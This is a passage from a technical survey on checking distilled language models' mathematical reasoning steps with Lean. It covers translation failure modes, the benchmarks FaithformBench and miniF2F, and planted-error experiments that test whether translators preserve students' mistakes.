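| ProofFlow, by Cabral and colleagues | 184 undergraduate proofs | 53.3% of steps free of errors with the graph, 42.8% without | With the graph, 38.9% failed in translation and 5.6% in proving |

*Safe* comes closest to the audit that distilled models need because it checks finished traces in Lean, but most of its gain does not depend on Lean. When a reward model alone picked the best of five Llama 3.1 solutions, accuracy on MATH-500 was 58.1%. Using the Lean labels alone gave 55.1%, and combining the two gave 60.0%.

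Its coverage figures come from a separate run on 43,652 steps that Llama 3.1 wrote for 500 training problems. The translator (GPT-4o) produced a valid Lean statement for 30,809 of them, and the prover settled 25,017 of those. The steps without a statement include some that the translator skipped. The prover was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which is far weaker than current provers, so a current one should leave a smaller share of the statements unproved.

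A step's label is weak evidence of whether the trace's final answer is right. Steps that Lean proved came from traces with a right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps it failed to prove. A trace with a wrong answer can contain many sound steps, which limits the gap. *Safe* also attributes the small gap to noise in the translator and prover, so it gives no precise score to individual steps.

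Ospanov and colleagues report larger gains from HERMES, which gives its verdicts to the model while it is still reasoning. The model can then revise a refuted step, so the final trace shows how well it reasons with help. The model also chooses which steps to submit. DeepSeek-V3.2 submitted about 5.5 steps per problem on MATH-500 and 10.4 on AIME. A student model might never submit a wrong step that it is confident in, and the coverage figures in the table exclude all steps that the model did not submit.

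HERMES also gives the translator up to three steps that it has already proved, chosen for their similarity to the current step. These become extra premises whether or not the model relied on them.

The gains may be partly due to the test conditions. Each problem had a limit of 8,192 tokens, or fragments of words, including the prompt. Qwen3-8B scored 20.0% on the 2025 AIME without HERMES and 30.0% with it, a difference of three problems out of 30. The limit probably cut off many solutions, since the copy of Qwen3-8B that Lee and colleagues trained on ordinary traces scored 71.7% on AIME problems.

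People checked a sample of the translations for DeepSeek-V3.2 and judged 86% of them accurate on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME. Geometry was the most common subject among sampled steps that HERMES could neither prove nor refute. Mathlib has about 5,800 entries on geometry and more than 56,000 on algebra.

Zhou and Zhang's system translates a solution into SimpleMath, a formal language close to ordinary mathematical notation. A language model, rather than a proof assistant, then judges each conclusion with the help of SymPy, a computer algebra program, and the SMT solver Z3. This tolerates gaps that a proof assistant would reject. When Zhou and Zhang instead had a language model translate whole solutions into the proof assistant Coq, fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed.

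MATH-VF was correct 95.7% of the time when it checked DeepSeek-V3's solutions to the MATH-500 problems. DeepSeek-V3 solved 89.5% of those problems, so a checker that approved every solution would be correct about 89.5% of the time. ProcessBench is a harder test, because the checker has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. MATH-VF averaged 74.1 out of 100 on that test, and a large reward model trained for such work averaged 78.3.

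The worked example in their paper shows the risk of leaving the verdict to a language model. The system must check whether x² < y whenever f(x) < 0, where f(x) = (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y − 1). It receives the function multiplied out and factors it with a wrong sign, as (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1). Z3 confirms that the claim follows from this factorization, and the system accepts it. The claim is false, because when x = 1 and y = 0.5, f(x) = −2 but x² is greater than y. Z3's result was correct for the formula it received. In a Lean proof, the kernel would have rejected the false factorization.

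StepProof gives the clearest picture of false alarms because Hu and colleagues ran it only on correct solutions. It verified every step in 6.1% of them on the first attempt, and in 27.9% with up to ten attempts at each failed step. Even with the retries, an auditor who treated unverified solutions as suspect would have wrongly flagged 72.1%. The translator was a small model, Llama 3 8B, and Isabelle had only its basic library, so a current system should do much better.

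In a smaller test, Hu and colleagues lightly edited the written solutions to 100 number theory problems to suit step-by-step checking. The share of solutions that passed in full rose from 6% to 12%. If wording can affect the pass rate this much, a change in writing style after distillation could be mistaken for a change in the quality of the reasoning.

ProofFlow separates failures by cause, and the main cause is translation. With the graph, about 94% of steps compiled, but a judging model found that many of the compiled statements did not match the original. The prover caused far fewer failures. With stronger models at each stage, giving each step only its own premises raised the share of error-free steps by 10.5 percentage points, which is good evidence that the graph helps.

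Cabral and colleagues also found real mistakes. With the graph, the system flagged a problem in the written proof at 2.2% of the 1,737 steps. One step equated 3a³ − 3a²b − 3ab² + 3b³ with (a² − b²)(a − b), although the first expression is three times the second. Other flags were for vague wording or missing assumptions, such as not stating that a complex number was nonzero. An auditor would have to decide whether to count those as errors. Since these were mostly sound proofs for undergraduates, the results don't show how many of a student model's mistakes such a system would find.

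### Systems that check only the answer

Much of the work that uses Lean on model output does not check the reasoning. In *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, Feng and Shi (2026) select among eight candidate answers to a problem. The usual method is to write a separate Lean theorem for each candidate, asserting that it is the correct answer. Feng and Shi instead translate the problem once and then replace only the answer in the resulting theorem, which reduces the average number of translations from eight to about 1.5. In their main experiments, the system picks the highest-ranked candidate whose theorem compiles, without requiring a proof. On MATH-500, their method raised the accuracy of a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, from 58.7% with separate translations to 67.5%.

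For the equation above, such a system with a prover could reject 8 and accept 7. It would also accept 7 from the student whose two mistakes cancelled out, because it isn't given the steps. It can also accept wrong answers. When Feng and Shi added a prover, it completed proofs for about 7% of wrong answers, because the translator had turned them into true statements.

Systems that translate whole proofs can also lose the original reasoning by replacing it with a different argument. In *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrite written proofs to suit Lean before translating them, and generate new ones where the originals are not rigorous. One of their examples is a competition problem about three whole numbers that add up to 12. The written solution uses a factorization and a classical inequality, while the Lean proof tries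 the possible values. Both prove the theorem, but the Lean proof would succeed even if the written argument were nonsense. Changing the argument is sensible when the goal is a formal proof, but it would defeat the purpose of an audit.

### No test before and after distillation

No system in these papers was run on the same model before and after distillation, or on a student and its teacher. In HERMES, Ospanov and colleagues happened to use Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2, the original student and the teacher in Jiang and colleagues' medical audit. But they did not distill one into the other, and they measured coverage and translation accuracy only for DeepSeek-V3.2. Feng and Shi tested Qwen3-8B alongside the distilled model, but looked only at answers.

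The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. Jiang and colleagues' GSM8K traces from before and after distillation could go through the same pipeline of splitter, translator and prover. People would also have to label a sample of steps from each model by hand, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the student had made more errors or the pipeline had handled the student's new writing style differently.

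## What a faithful translation is and how translations go wrong

Translation caused most of the failures in ProofFlow. Many of the formal statements did not match the original steps, so a better prover would not have prevented these failures.

### Meaning, truth and three kinds of failure

The premises of a formal statement include the type of each variable, such as "x is a real number". *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls a translation faithful if it has the same logical meaning as the reasoning step it translates. In the paper's example, a, b and c are real numbers with a > b and b > c, so a > c. If a student instead concludes that c > a, a faithful translation must also conclude that c > a, even though this makes the formal statement false.

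*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives a more exact account of "same meaning". It treats the meaning of a description as the set of values its author intends to allow. A formula is sound if it allows only intended values, complete if it allows all of them, and correct if it is both. For the premise "x² = 9", with x real, the intended values are 3 and −3. The formula "x² = 9 and x > 0" is sound but incomplete because it excludes −3. The formula "x² ≥ 9" is complete but unsound because it also allows other values, such as 10.

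A step is valid if every case that satisfies its premises also satisfies its conclusion. A translation that preserves both the premises and the conclusion must therefore meet two conditions:

1. If the step is valid, the formal statement is true.
2. If the step is invalid, the formal statement is false.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Cornish and colleagues imagine a translator that outputs "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one. It meets both conditions but discards the step's content. It would also have to determine whether each step was valid before translating it, so the proof checker would be redundant.

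A well-formed translation can therefore be unfaithful in three ways. Error induction turns a valid step into a false statement, and silent correction turns an invalid step into a true one. Semantic drift, the imaginary translator's error, changes what a step means but not whether it is true.

In an audit, error induction causes false alarms and silent correction causes missed errors. Semantic drift does less harm, because proving or refuting the drifted statement still gives the right verdict on the step. But a counterexample to that statement may be unrelated to the student's mistake, and if a later step uses the statement as a premise, the verdict on the later step may be wrong.

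### Stronger and weaker statements

The set-based account also lets us predict which failure a change can cause. Let P be the set of cases that satisfy the premises of a step and C the set that satisfy its conclusion. The step is valid when P lies inside C, written P ⊆ C. Let P′ and C′ be the corresponding sets for the translation.

If the translator strengthens the premises or weakens the conclusion, then P′ ⊆ P and C ⊆ C′. A valid step stays true, because P′ ⊆ P ⊆ C ⊆ C′, but an invalid step may become true, because the change can remove every counterexample. For example, in "x² = 9, so x = 3", P is {3, −3} and C is {3}. Adding the premise x > 0 removes the counterexample −3, so P′ is {3}, which is a subset of C.

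If the translator does the opposite, so that P ⊆ P′ and C′ ⊆ C, an invalid step still translates to a false statement, because any case in P but outside C is also in P′ but outside C′. However, a valid step may also translate to a false statement.

| Change in translation | Failure it can cause |
|---|---|
| Extra or stronger premise | Silent correction |
| Weaker conclusion | Silent correction |
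| Missing or weaker premise | Error induction |
| Stronger conclusion | Error induction |

A change of number type, or a function with an unexpected definition, can cause either failure.

### How translators change a statement

If the translator types a variable as a natural number, subtraction stops at zero and division drops the remainder. Lean's documentation page *Natural numbers* lists 5 − 10 = 0 as a theorem and gives 2 as the value of 10 / 4. A student who shares 10 pies among 4 people and writes "10 ÷ 4 = 2" has made a mistake, but the equation is true for Lean's natural numbers.

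The same conventions can make a correct claim false. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example with the expressions a² + 1 and b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Every value of the first is also a value of the second. For instance, both equal 2 when a = 1 and b = 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so 1 − 4 becomes 0 and the second expression equals 5 when b = 1. No other b gives 2 either, so the formal claim is false.

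A wrong type can also make the premises contradict each other, and then any conclusion follows. For example, the step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" is wrong because the right value is 9 × 5 = 45. A prover can refute the step if x is a real number, but if x is a natural number, no x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion follows. Cornish and colleagues found that Kimina, a translator trained for this task, made x a real number when they gave it the correct step, but a natural number when they replaced 45 with 51.

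Contradictions can also come from small oversights about zero. One formal problem concerned an infinite word with a minimal period N, meaning it repeats every N letters and no smaller number works. The Lean version required that no natural number below N be a period. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and every word matches itself when shifted by zero places, so no word could satisfy the premise. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that this made the theorem trivial to prove.

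Some library functions differ from the ones students learn. In Mathlib, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative number. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a case where Lean treated the exponent in 12^(1/7) as division of natural numbers, which rounds down. The exponent became 0, so the expression equaled 1.

Cube roots cause a less obvious problem. At school, the cube root of −8 is −2, but in Mathlib (−8)^(1/3) equals 1, because the definition uses complex numbers. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found a competition problem that this affects. The task is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778, given that r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3. Under Mathlib's definition, a negative r can satisfy the premise but not the conclusion, so the formal version is false.

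Translators also drop conditions. In one olympiad problem, 997 points lie in a plane, the midpoint of every pair is colored red, and the solver must prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the formal statement is false.

The effect of dropping a condition can be hard to judge. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a textbook exercise on linear maps whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions, because the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees the subspace the proof needs. The omission changed the meaning of the exercise but not its truth, so it is a case of semantic drift.

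Adding a helpful assumption has the opposite effect to dropping a condition. In "x² = 3x, so x = 3", the student has forgotten that x could be 0. A translator that adds the premise x ≠ 0, perhaps because the student evidently divided by x, turns the invalid step into a true statement.

A weakened goal can do the same. In miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition and textbook problems with Lean versions, one problem is to find the maximum of an expression, which is 112. The original Lean version only requires a proof that the expression is at most 112. This is harmless when the answer is right, but if a student's answer is 120, the same style of translation produces "at most 120", which is true.

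The goal can also be wrong in a way that makes it stronger. Lu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *FORMALALIGN*, give a problem about imaginary units in which 7 ligs equal 4 lags and 9 lags equal 20 lugs. The task is to show that 80 lugs equal 63 ligs. With clearer variable names, the faulty translation amounts to this:

```lean
theorem ligs (lig lag lug : ℝ)
    (pos_lig : lig > 0) (pos_lag : lag > 0) (pos_lug : lug > 0)
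    (first : 7 * lig = 4 * lag) (second : 9 * lag = 20 * lug) :
    80 * lug = 63 := by
  sorry
```

The conclusion should be 63 * lig = 80 * lug. Without "lig", the conclusion gives a lug one particular size, which does not follow from the ratios. A prover can refute the theorem by setting lug = 1, lag = 20/9 and lig = 80/63. The translation turns a correct claim into a false one, although it compiles and shares most of its text with the correct version.

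Other mistakes come from misreading ordinary language. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes a test problem in which donuts come in dozens at $7.49 per dozen and a customer needs at least 550. The answer is 46 dozen, or $344.54. Kimina's translation required the number of donuts to be a multiple of 12 but priced each donut, rather than each dozen, at $7.49. It also contained a type error, but fixing only that would leave the formal statement false even though the answer is correct. Audits of word problems, such as those in GSM8K, are especially prone to misreadings like this.

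### A translation that is too narrow

A translator can copy part of a step accurately and still lose the mistake. Suppose a student writes "x is 20% less than 50, so x = 50 − 20 = 30". The subtraction is right, but 20% of 50 is 10, so x should be 40. Here are two possible translations:

```lean
theorem narrow : (50 : ℝ) - 20 = 30 := by norm_num

theorem full (x : ℝ) (h : x = 50 - 20 / 100 * 50) : x = 30 := by
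  sorry
```

Lean accepts the proof of the first theorem. A prover can refute the second, because its premise gives x = 40. The first translation is a silent correction, even though the translator repaired nothing and added no assumption. The translator left out x and the percentage, so Lean checks the arithmetic but not the student's interpretation of "20% less".

A system that looks for numerical operations to check could easily produce the narrow version, since "50 − 20 = 30" is the only complete equation in the sentence. Harmonic's version of miniF2F contains a similar shortcut. One problem defines a new operation, a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ, and the task is to prove that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. The formal version states only that 2⁶ + 6² = 100. This statement already applies the definition, so checking it could not reveal a student's mistake in applying it.

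The fuller translation can also fail if x has the wrong type. If x is a natural number, Lean evaluates 20 / 100 as 0, which makes x equal to 50. Lean still refutes the student's answer of 30, but with the wrong counterexample, so this is semantic drift. If the student had correctly answered 40, Lean would refute that too, which would be error induction.

### Errors in published benchmarks

Even statements that researchers have published and used for years contain many of these faults. Ospanov and colleagues reviewed all of miniF2F and found an error in about 40% of its formal statements. They corrected more than 300 statements, partly to restore the difficulty of the original competition problems.

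Sixteen of the formal statements were impossible to prove. Another 169 were easier than the original problems, and the researchers considered 81 of those excessively simplified. This imbalance is worrying for an audit, because strengthening premises and weakening conclusions are the changes that can hide errors. But miniF2F contains problems with correct answers, so these counts don't measure how often translators would hide a student's mistakes.

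Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, including miniF2F, and got 4,833 findings. Around 70% concerned conventions of arithmetic, such as possible division by zero or subtraction that stops at zero. Many of these are only warnings, and some problems appear in several versions, so the total is not an error rate. The software could certify a fault in 398 findings, half of which were unproved axioms in the files of one benchmark, ProverBench, rather than mistranslations.

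The checks also found counterexamples to three statements in each of the two corrected versions of miniF2F. This conflicts with Ospanov and colleagues' report that every corrected statement has a formal proof.

Faults in a translation can go unnoticed until someone tries to prove the formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of one of Paul Erdős's problems. The formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

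Benchmark maintainers and auditors need to treat false statements in the original text differently. One ProverBench problem gives the solution of an equation with two variables swapped. A maintainer should correct it, because a false theorem is useless for testing provers. If a student had made the same error, an auditor would need the translator to keep the variables swapped.

### Translation accuracy in late 2026

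How accurate models are found to be at translating mathematics depends on the material, the number of attempts and who judges the translations.

| Translator | Material | Judge | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | miniF2F test problems | Lean experts | 55.3% in one attempt |
| Kimina | miniF2F test problems | Lean experts | 88.1% in one attempt |
| StepFun-Formalizer | FormalMATH-Lite, mostly high-school level | Formal comparison with a reference | 40.5% in one attempt |
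| StepFun-Formalizer | ProverBench, mostly textbook problems | Formal comparison with a reference | 26.7% in one attempt |
| Sage | 300 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH | Language model | 50.3% in one attempt, 73.3% within four |
| Sage | 175 International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Language model | 87.4% within four attempts |

Ospanov and colleagues, who reported the results for Herald and Kimina, also compared human experts with a language model as judges of the translations. With up to 128 attempts per problem, Herald's accuracy was about 97% according to the language model but 66% according to the experts. Part of the gap is probably because the experts read only the first translation that compiled, while the language model had many more chances to approve one. With a single attempt, the language model was stricter than the experts and gave Kimina 58.6%. A language model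 can therefore judge translations too leniently or too strictly.

Wu and colleagues count a translation as correct only if Lean can prove it equivalent to a human-written reference using one simple search command. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) warns that tests of this kind reject correct translations that use a different formulation. The references can also be wrong, since Ammanamanchi and colleagues found faults in both FormalMATH-Lite and ProverBench. StepFun-Formalizer's low scores therefore probably understate its accuracy.

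Sage, the most recent system in the table, divides translation into four stages and revises its drafts using compiler errors and criticism from a language model. In *SAGE*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) tested it on Omni-MATH problems without showing it the solutions. Nearly all of those problems are questions, which are awkward to translate because a Lean theorem must state a claim. The translator has to guess the answer, leave a placeholder, or claim only that an answer exists. Steps in a trace are usually easier in this respect because they already make claims.

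The human check of translations in HERMES is the best evidence on how accurately steps are translated. Together with Kimina's 88.1%, it suggests that 80% to 90% of translations are accurate for competition mathematics, although current general-purpose models may do better.

Accuracy is likely to be lower in some fields. *MechGeo* (2026) reports that three experts reviewed 200 geometry statements that Claude Opus 4.8 had written in Lean. A search for counterexamples then refuted 22 of them, exposing errors the experts had missed, such as failing to exclude degenerate figures. *FormalTCS* (2026) found that translating statements from research papers in theoretical computer science more often produced errors that experts had to correct than writing complete proofs did.

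All these figures have a more basic limitation for an audit because, as Cornish and colleagues point out, tests of translators usually assume that the original statements are correct. A translator that always wrote the nearest true statement could do well on such tests and still hide every mistake in a student's trace.

### Sentences with more than one reading

A translation is also hard to judge when the original is ambiguous. Mensfelt and colleagues note that formalizations of the same expression can differ in names, structure or level of abstraction and still be correct. For example, "x is at least 3" can become either x ≥ 3 or 3 ≤ x.

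Other differences affect the verdict. According to *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), people use "positive" to mean either greater than zero or at least zero, depending on the context. Mathematicians also disagree about whether zero is a natural number. A student's step "n is a natural number, so n ≥ 1" is valid under one convention but invalid under Lean's, which includes zero. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) discusses competing formalizations using the sentence "Every student passed some exam". The usual reading allows each student to have passed a different exam, but the sentence could also mean that everyone passed the same one.

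Asking a student model what a sentence in its trace means is less useful than asking a human author, because the model's answer is also generated text and may not match how it used the sentence in the trace. The surrounding steps and the original problem are usually better evidence of the meaning.

A translator may, like a sympathetic reader, choose the interpretation that makes a sentence true. That may be what the student meant, or it may silently correct a mistake. The risk is greatest when the translator interprets each step separately. Suppose a student writes "x² is positive for every real x, so we can divide by x²". If the translator reads "positive" as "at least zero" when checking the claim and as "greater than zero" when checking the inference, both pass, although the argument fails when x = 0. To catch the error, the audit has to use the formal conclusion of the first part, unchanged,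 as the premise of the second.

Experts can also disagree about what ordinary notation implies. One miniF2F problem contains an equation with three fractions, and its original Lean version assumes that the denominators are not zero. Ospanov and colleagues removed those assumptions because the written problem does not state them. But in ordinary mathematics, an equation with fractions makes sense only if the denominators are nonzero, so the original version was also reasonable. Removing the assumptions makes this theorem harder to prove but does not affect whether it is true.

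*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that no AI can determine in general whether a statement is ambiguous. Its example applies simple algebra to a number that may not be well defined, and checking this can require solving a very hard computational problem. If the number is not well defined, there is no faithful translation, so any version that Lean accepts is a mistranslation. Most steps in a student's trace are much simpler, and for those an auditor can translate each reasonable reading and report the step as ambiguous if the verdicts differ.

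## Experiments on whether translators preserve errors

In 2026, two groups tested whether translators preserve errors by planting mistakes in correct mathematics. Cornish and colleagues altered single steps, while Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, altered written proofs and had models translate each proof as a whole. Both groups tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, which preserved errors well in single steps but rarely in whole proofs.

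### Falsified steps

Cornish and colleagues built FaithformBench from ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions by Qwen and Llama models. Human experts had judged 1,179 of the solutions free of errors, and GPT-5.2 turned each of these into a dependency graph. The researchers set aside 2,298 steps that only introduce a name or a value, which left 12,784 steps to test. The problems range from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to competition mathematics (MATH) and olympiad-level problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).

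GPT-5.2 then falsified each step. It was told to change only the conclusion and to make the mistake plausible, for example by dropping a coefficient or getting a sign wrong. This produced 12,784 pairs, each with a correct step and a nearly identical wrong one.

The translator writes a Lean statement for each step in a pair, and a prover tries to prove or refute each statement. Because the researchers know which step is wrong, they can use the prover's results to detect silent corrections and error induction without a reference translation or a judge to assess meaning.

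The method works only if the falsified steps are false. Three language models judged every falsified step and, on average, considered 97.8% of the falsifications effective. Four people then labeled a sample of 219 falsifications and agreed with one of those models, GPT-5.2, on 95.9% of them. In seven of the nine disagreements, the person accepted a falsification that the model had rejected, so the true rate may be slightly higher than 97.8%. Leaving out the doubtful steps changed no translator's overall score by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

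### How the score works

With N pairs of steps, FaithformBench measures three rates:

- FNR is the share of the N correct steps whose translations the prover refuted, which indicates error induction.
- FPR is the share of the N falsified steps whose translations the prover proved, which indicates silent correction.
- AFFR is the share of all 2N steps for which the translator produced no valid Lean statement.

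Cornish and colleagues combine them into an "unfaithfulness lower bound":

$$\text{UFLB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FNR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FPR} + \text{AFFR}$$

The first two rates are halved because each covers only half of the steps. Suppose a translator handles 100 pairs, or 200 steps. The prover refutes 4 translations of correct steps and proves 20 translations of wrong ones, and 10 steps get no valid translation. UFLB is then 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.17, or 34 failures in 200 steps.

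The score is a lower bound because the test doesn't count every failure. If the prover can neither prove nor refute a statement, the test counts no failure, even if the translation is wrong. The test also misses semantic drift, so the imaginary translator that writes only "0 = 0" or "0 = 1" would get a perfect score of zero.

The prover, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, made two attempts to prove each statement and two to prove its negation. A stronger prover would prove or disprove more statements, so it could only raise the score on the same translations.

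An auditor should not choose a translator by this score alone. Suppose a second translator also handles 100 pairs. The prover refutes none of the correct steps but proves 30 of the wrong ones, and 2 steps get no valid translation. The second translator's UFLB is 0.16, slightly better than the first's 0.17, but its translations make 30 wrong steps provable instead of 20.

### Specialized and general translators

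The four specialized translators, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters and extra training in writing Lean statements, showed a similar pattern. Goedel had the best overall score, followed by StepFun and then, by a wider margin, Kimina and Herald. Goedel's translations of correct steps were the least likely to be false, and on the three harder sets it was the only one that produced valid Lean more than 90% of the time. But it also had the highest rate of silent correction on those three sets. On GSM8K, all four had high rates.

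Cornish and colleagues see a tension between preserving valid steps and preserving invalid ones, but part of this pattern comes from how they calculate the rates. The denominator of FPR includes every falsified step, even those without a valid translation. A translator that produces valid Lean for only half of the falsified steps therefore cannot silently correct more than half of them. Herald failed to produce valid Lean most often, so it had fewer opportunities to correct errors than Goedel. Dividing by the number of valid translations would more fairly measure a translator's tendency to correct errors. Four translators are also too few to establish a general rule.

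Goedel is the best of this group, but *SAGE* reports that the Sage system did better on Omni-MATH problems. Sage produced a correct translation within four attempts 73.3% of the time, compared with 42.0% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2. Those problems contained no planted mistakes, so the figures don't show whether Sage preserves errors.

The general-purpose translators were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen Plus and GPT-5.2, and all four silently corrected fewer errors than the specialized ones. Opus and Gemini also had better overall scores than Goedel on every set of problems. The prover confirmed the most correct steps when Opus translated them and refuted the most falsified steps when Gemini did. A translator can therefore do well on both correct and falsified steps.

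However, the general models had two advantages. They are much larger, and their prompt included an instruction to formalize mistakes exactly as written. Two of the three worked examples in the prompt contained false statements. Without a run that omits this instruction, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the prompt.

The prompt may also encourage translations that are too narrow. In one of its examples, a man starts with $5,000 and receives $4,000 from one bank and $8,000 from another. The step gives the total as $14,365, and the sample translation contains only the sum 5000 + 4000 + 8000 = 14365. This preserves the arithmetic mistake. But if a student had added the wrong amounts correctly, a translation in this style would hide the error. FaithformBench is unlikely to reveal this weakness, because most of its steps are calculations and the mistakes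 planted in them are in the conclusions.

### How false steps became provable

Cornish and colleagues give examples from both groups of translators:

| Translator | Falsified step | Translation | Why a prover can prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | The translator corrected the number |
| GPT-5.2 | A line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | 12 = 12 | The segment has disappeared |
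| Qwen Plus | 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same equation for natural numbers | Both sides round down to 0 |
| Qwen Plus | Three equations about a problem's unknowns, one with 32 instead of 30 | Some numbers satisfy the three equations | The numbers no longer have to fit the problem |
| Kimina | 1000 − 2 = 686 | The same equation with extra premises | The premises contradict each other |
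| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change = amount paid + total cost | The same equation as both premise and conclusion | The translator assumed what it had to prove |

Only StepFun's translation corrects the mistake in the ordinary sense. Several others keep the wrong number or formula, so an auditor who only searched the Lean code for the student's "12" or "686" would find it and might conclude that the translation had preserved the error.

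Kimina's translation of the false step about 3ˣ = 5 also relied on contradictory premises, because it made x a natural number. The researchers ran the specialized translators without random sampling, so changing 45 to 51 in the step probably caused the change in x's type. One pair isn't enough to estimate how common this is.

Error induction also occurred when Herald turned a correct step into a false statement. The step says that the cubes of the three roots of x³ + 3x − 1 add up to 3. Herald kept the fact that the product of the roots is 1 but omitted the condition that they are roots of this polynomial. The prover refuted this version with 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 but whose cubes add up to −1.

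To check whether the results depended on GPT-5.2's choice of mistakes, Cornish and colleagues repeated the test of the specialized translators using mistakes made by a simple program, which usually changed the last number in a step or swapped an operator. The shares of proved, refuted, unresolved and untranslated steps changed by 2.5 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the translators stayed the same.

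The main exception was Goedel on the three harder sets, where the prover proved 9 to 11 points more of Goedel's translations of altered steps. Cornish and colleagues suggest that cruder mistakes are easier for a strong model to notice and correct. Some of the increase could instead come from alterations that left a step true, such as changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd". But the same alterations raised the rate by at most 5 points for the other translators.

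### Edits to written proofs

Gui and colleagues gave models a problem and its written proof and asked them to translate both into Lean. The researchers used 244 problems from miniF2F and 500 from MATH-500. They edited the texts by changing a number, reversing a symbol (such as + to − or ≤ to ≥), or deleting the reason for a step while keeping its result. An automated check confirmed that each of the 2,637 edited texts differed from the original in only one place.

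In one example, a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and the edit changes 14 to 16. A faithful translation has to contain 2x = 16. A language model checked whether each Lean proof contained the edited value, the original value or neither. One of the researchers reviewed 150 of its labels, including some for deleted reasons, and questioned two.

The seven systems were four provers that the researchers repurposed as translators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ProofFlow, and ProofBridge, which was trained specifically to translate proofs. When a Lean proof clearly contained either the edited or the original version, the provers and Gemini kept edits to numbers and symbols 6.3% of the time on average, compared with 26.1% for ProofFlow and 41.8% for ProofBridge.

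These averages exclude proofs in which neither version appears, usually because the model finishes the proof with a single automatic tactic, such as `norm_num`, or proves the theorem by a different route. These cases are also failures for an audit, because the written step never reaches the checker. The table uses the paper's counts to include them, so it covers all 1,274 edits to numbers and symbols in the proofs.

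| System | Kept the edit | Restored the original | Neither version visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 1.7B | 1% | 12% | 87% |
| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 3% | 42% | 55% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 3% | 42% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| ProofBridge | 20% | 28% | 52% |
| ProofFlow | 20% | 59% | 21% |

By this count, ProofBridge and ProofFlow each kept 254 edits. ProofFlow's output contained either the original or the edited value much more often than ProofBridge's, probably because ProofFlow translates a proof in separate steps, but that value was usually the original. In one case, the researchers changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²". ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2² in Lean and included a short proof of it.

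ProofFlow's result matters for an audit because an auditor would use a similar step-by-step pipeline. Gui and colleagues ran it with Gemini-2.5-Flash to build the graph and Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B to translate the steps. On the harder parts of FaithformBench, Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B silently corrected more errors than any other translator tested. However, the graph builder could have restored the original value before translation, since it rewrites each step to make sense on its own. The experiment doesn't show which component was responsible.

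### Deleted reasons and reworded proofs

The models also tended to fill gaps. One example proof starts with (x − 3)² ≥ 0, expands this to x² − 6x + 9 ≥ 0, and concludes that x² − 6x + 10 ≥ 1. If an edit deletes everything before the conclusion, Gui and colleagues want the translation to leave the conclusion unproved or assume it, so that the gap remains visible.

On miniF2F, the systems supplied a new justification in 57% to 86% of the cases that the judge could classify. ProofFlow left the gap in 28.6% of them and ProofBridge in 13.6%. The smallest Kimina prover left the most gaps, 42.6% on miniF2F and 59.7% on MATH-500. In about two-thirds of these cases, it left the entire proof empty. Excluding empty proofs, no system left more than 40% of the gaps.

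This result is weaker evidence against an audit than the results for numbers and symbols. The judge counted even one short automatic tactic as a new justification, and the prompt had asked for Lean that compiles. In a step-by-step audit, the translator would write only the statement, and the prover would fill in routine justifications. But if the auditor wants to know whether the student gave a reason, a translator that supplies one hides the omission.

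Gui and colleagues also tested reworded versions of correct proofs. Two language models paraphrased each problem and proof, either freely or as numbered steps. A translation counted as fully correct if it compiled and a judge decided that both the statement and the proof matched the text. On miniF2F, one set of paraphrases raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score from 1.2% to 12.7%, or from about 3 problems to 31. ProofBridge beat Gemini by 4.1 points on the original wording but lost to it on all four sets of paraphrases.

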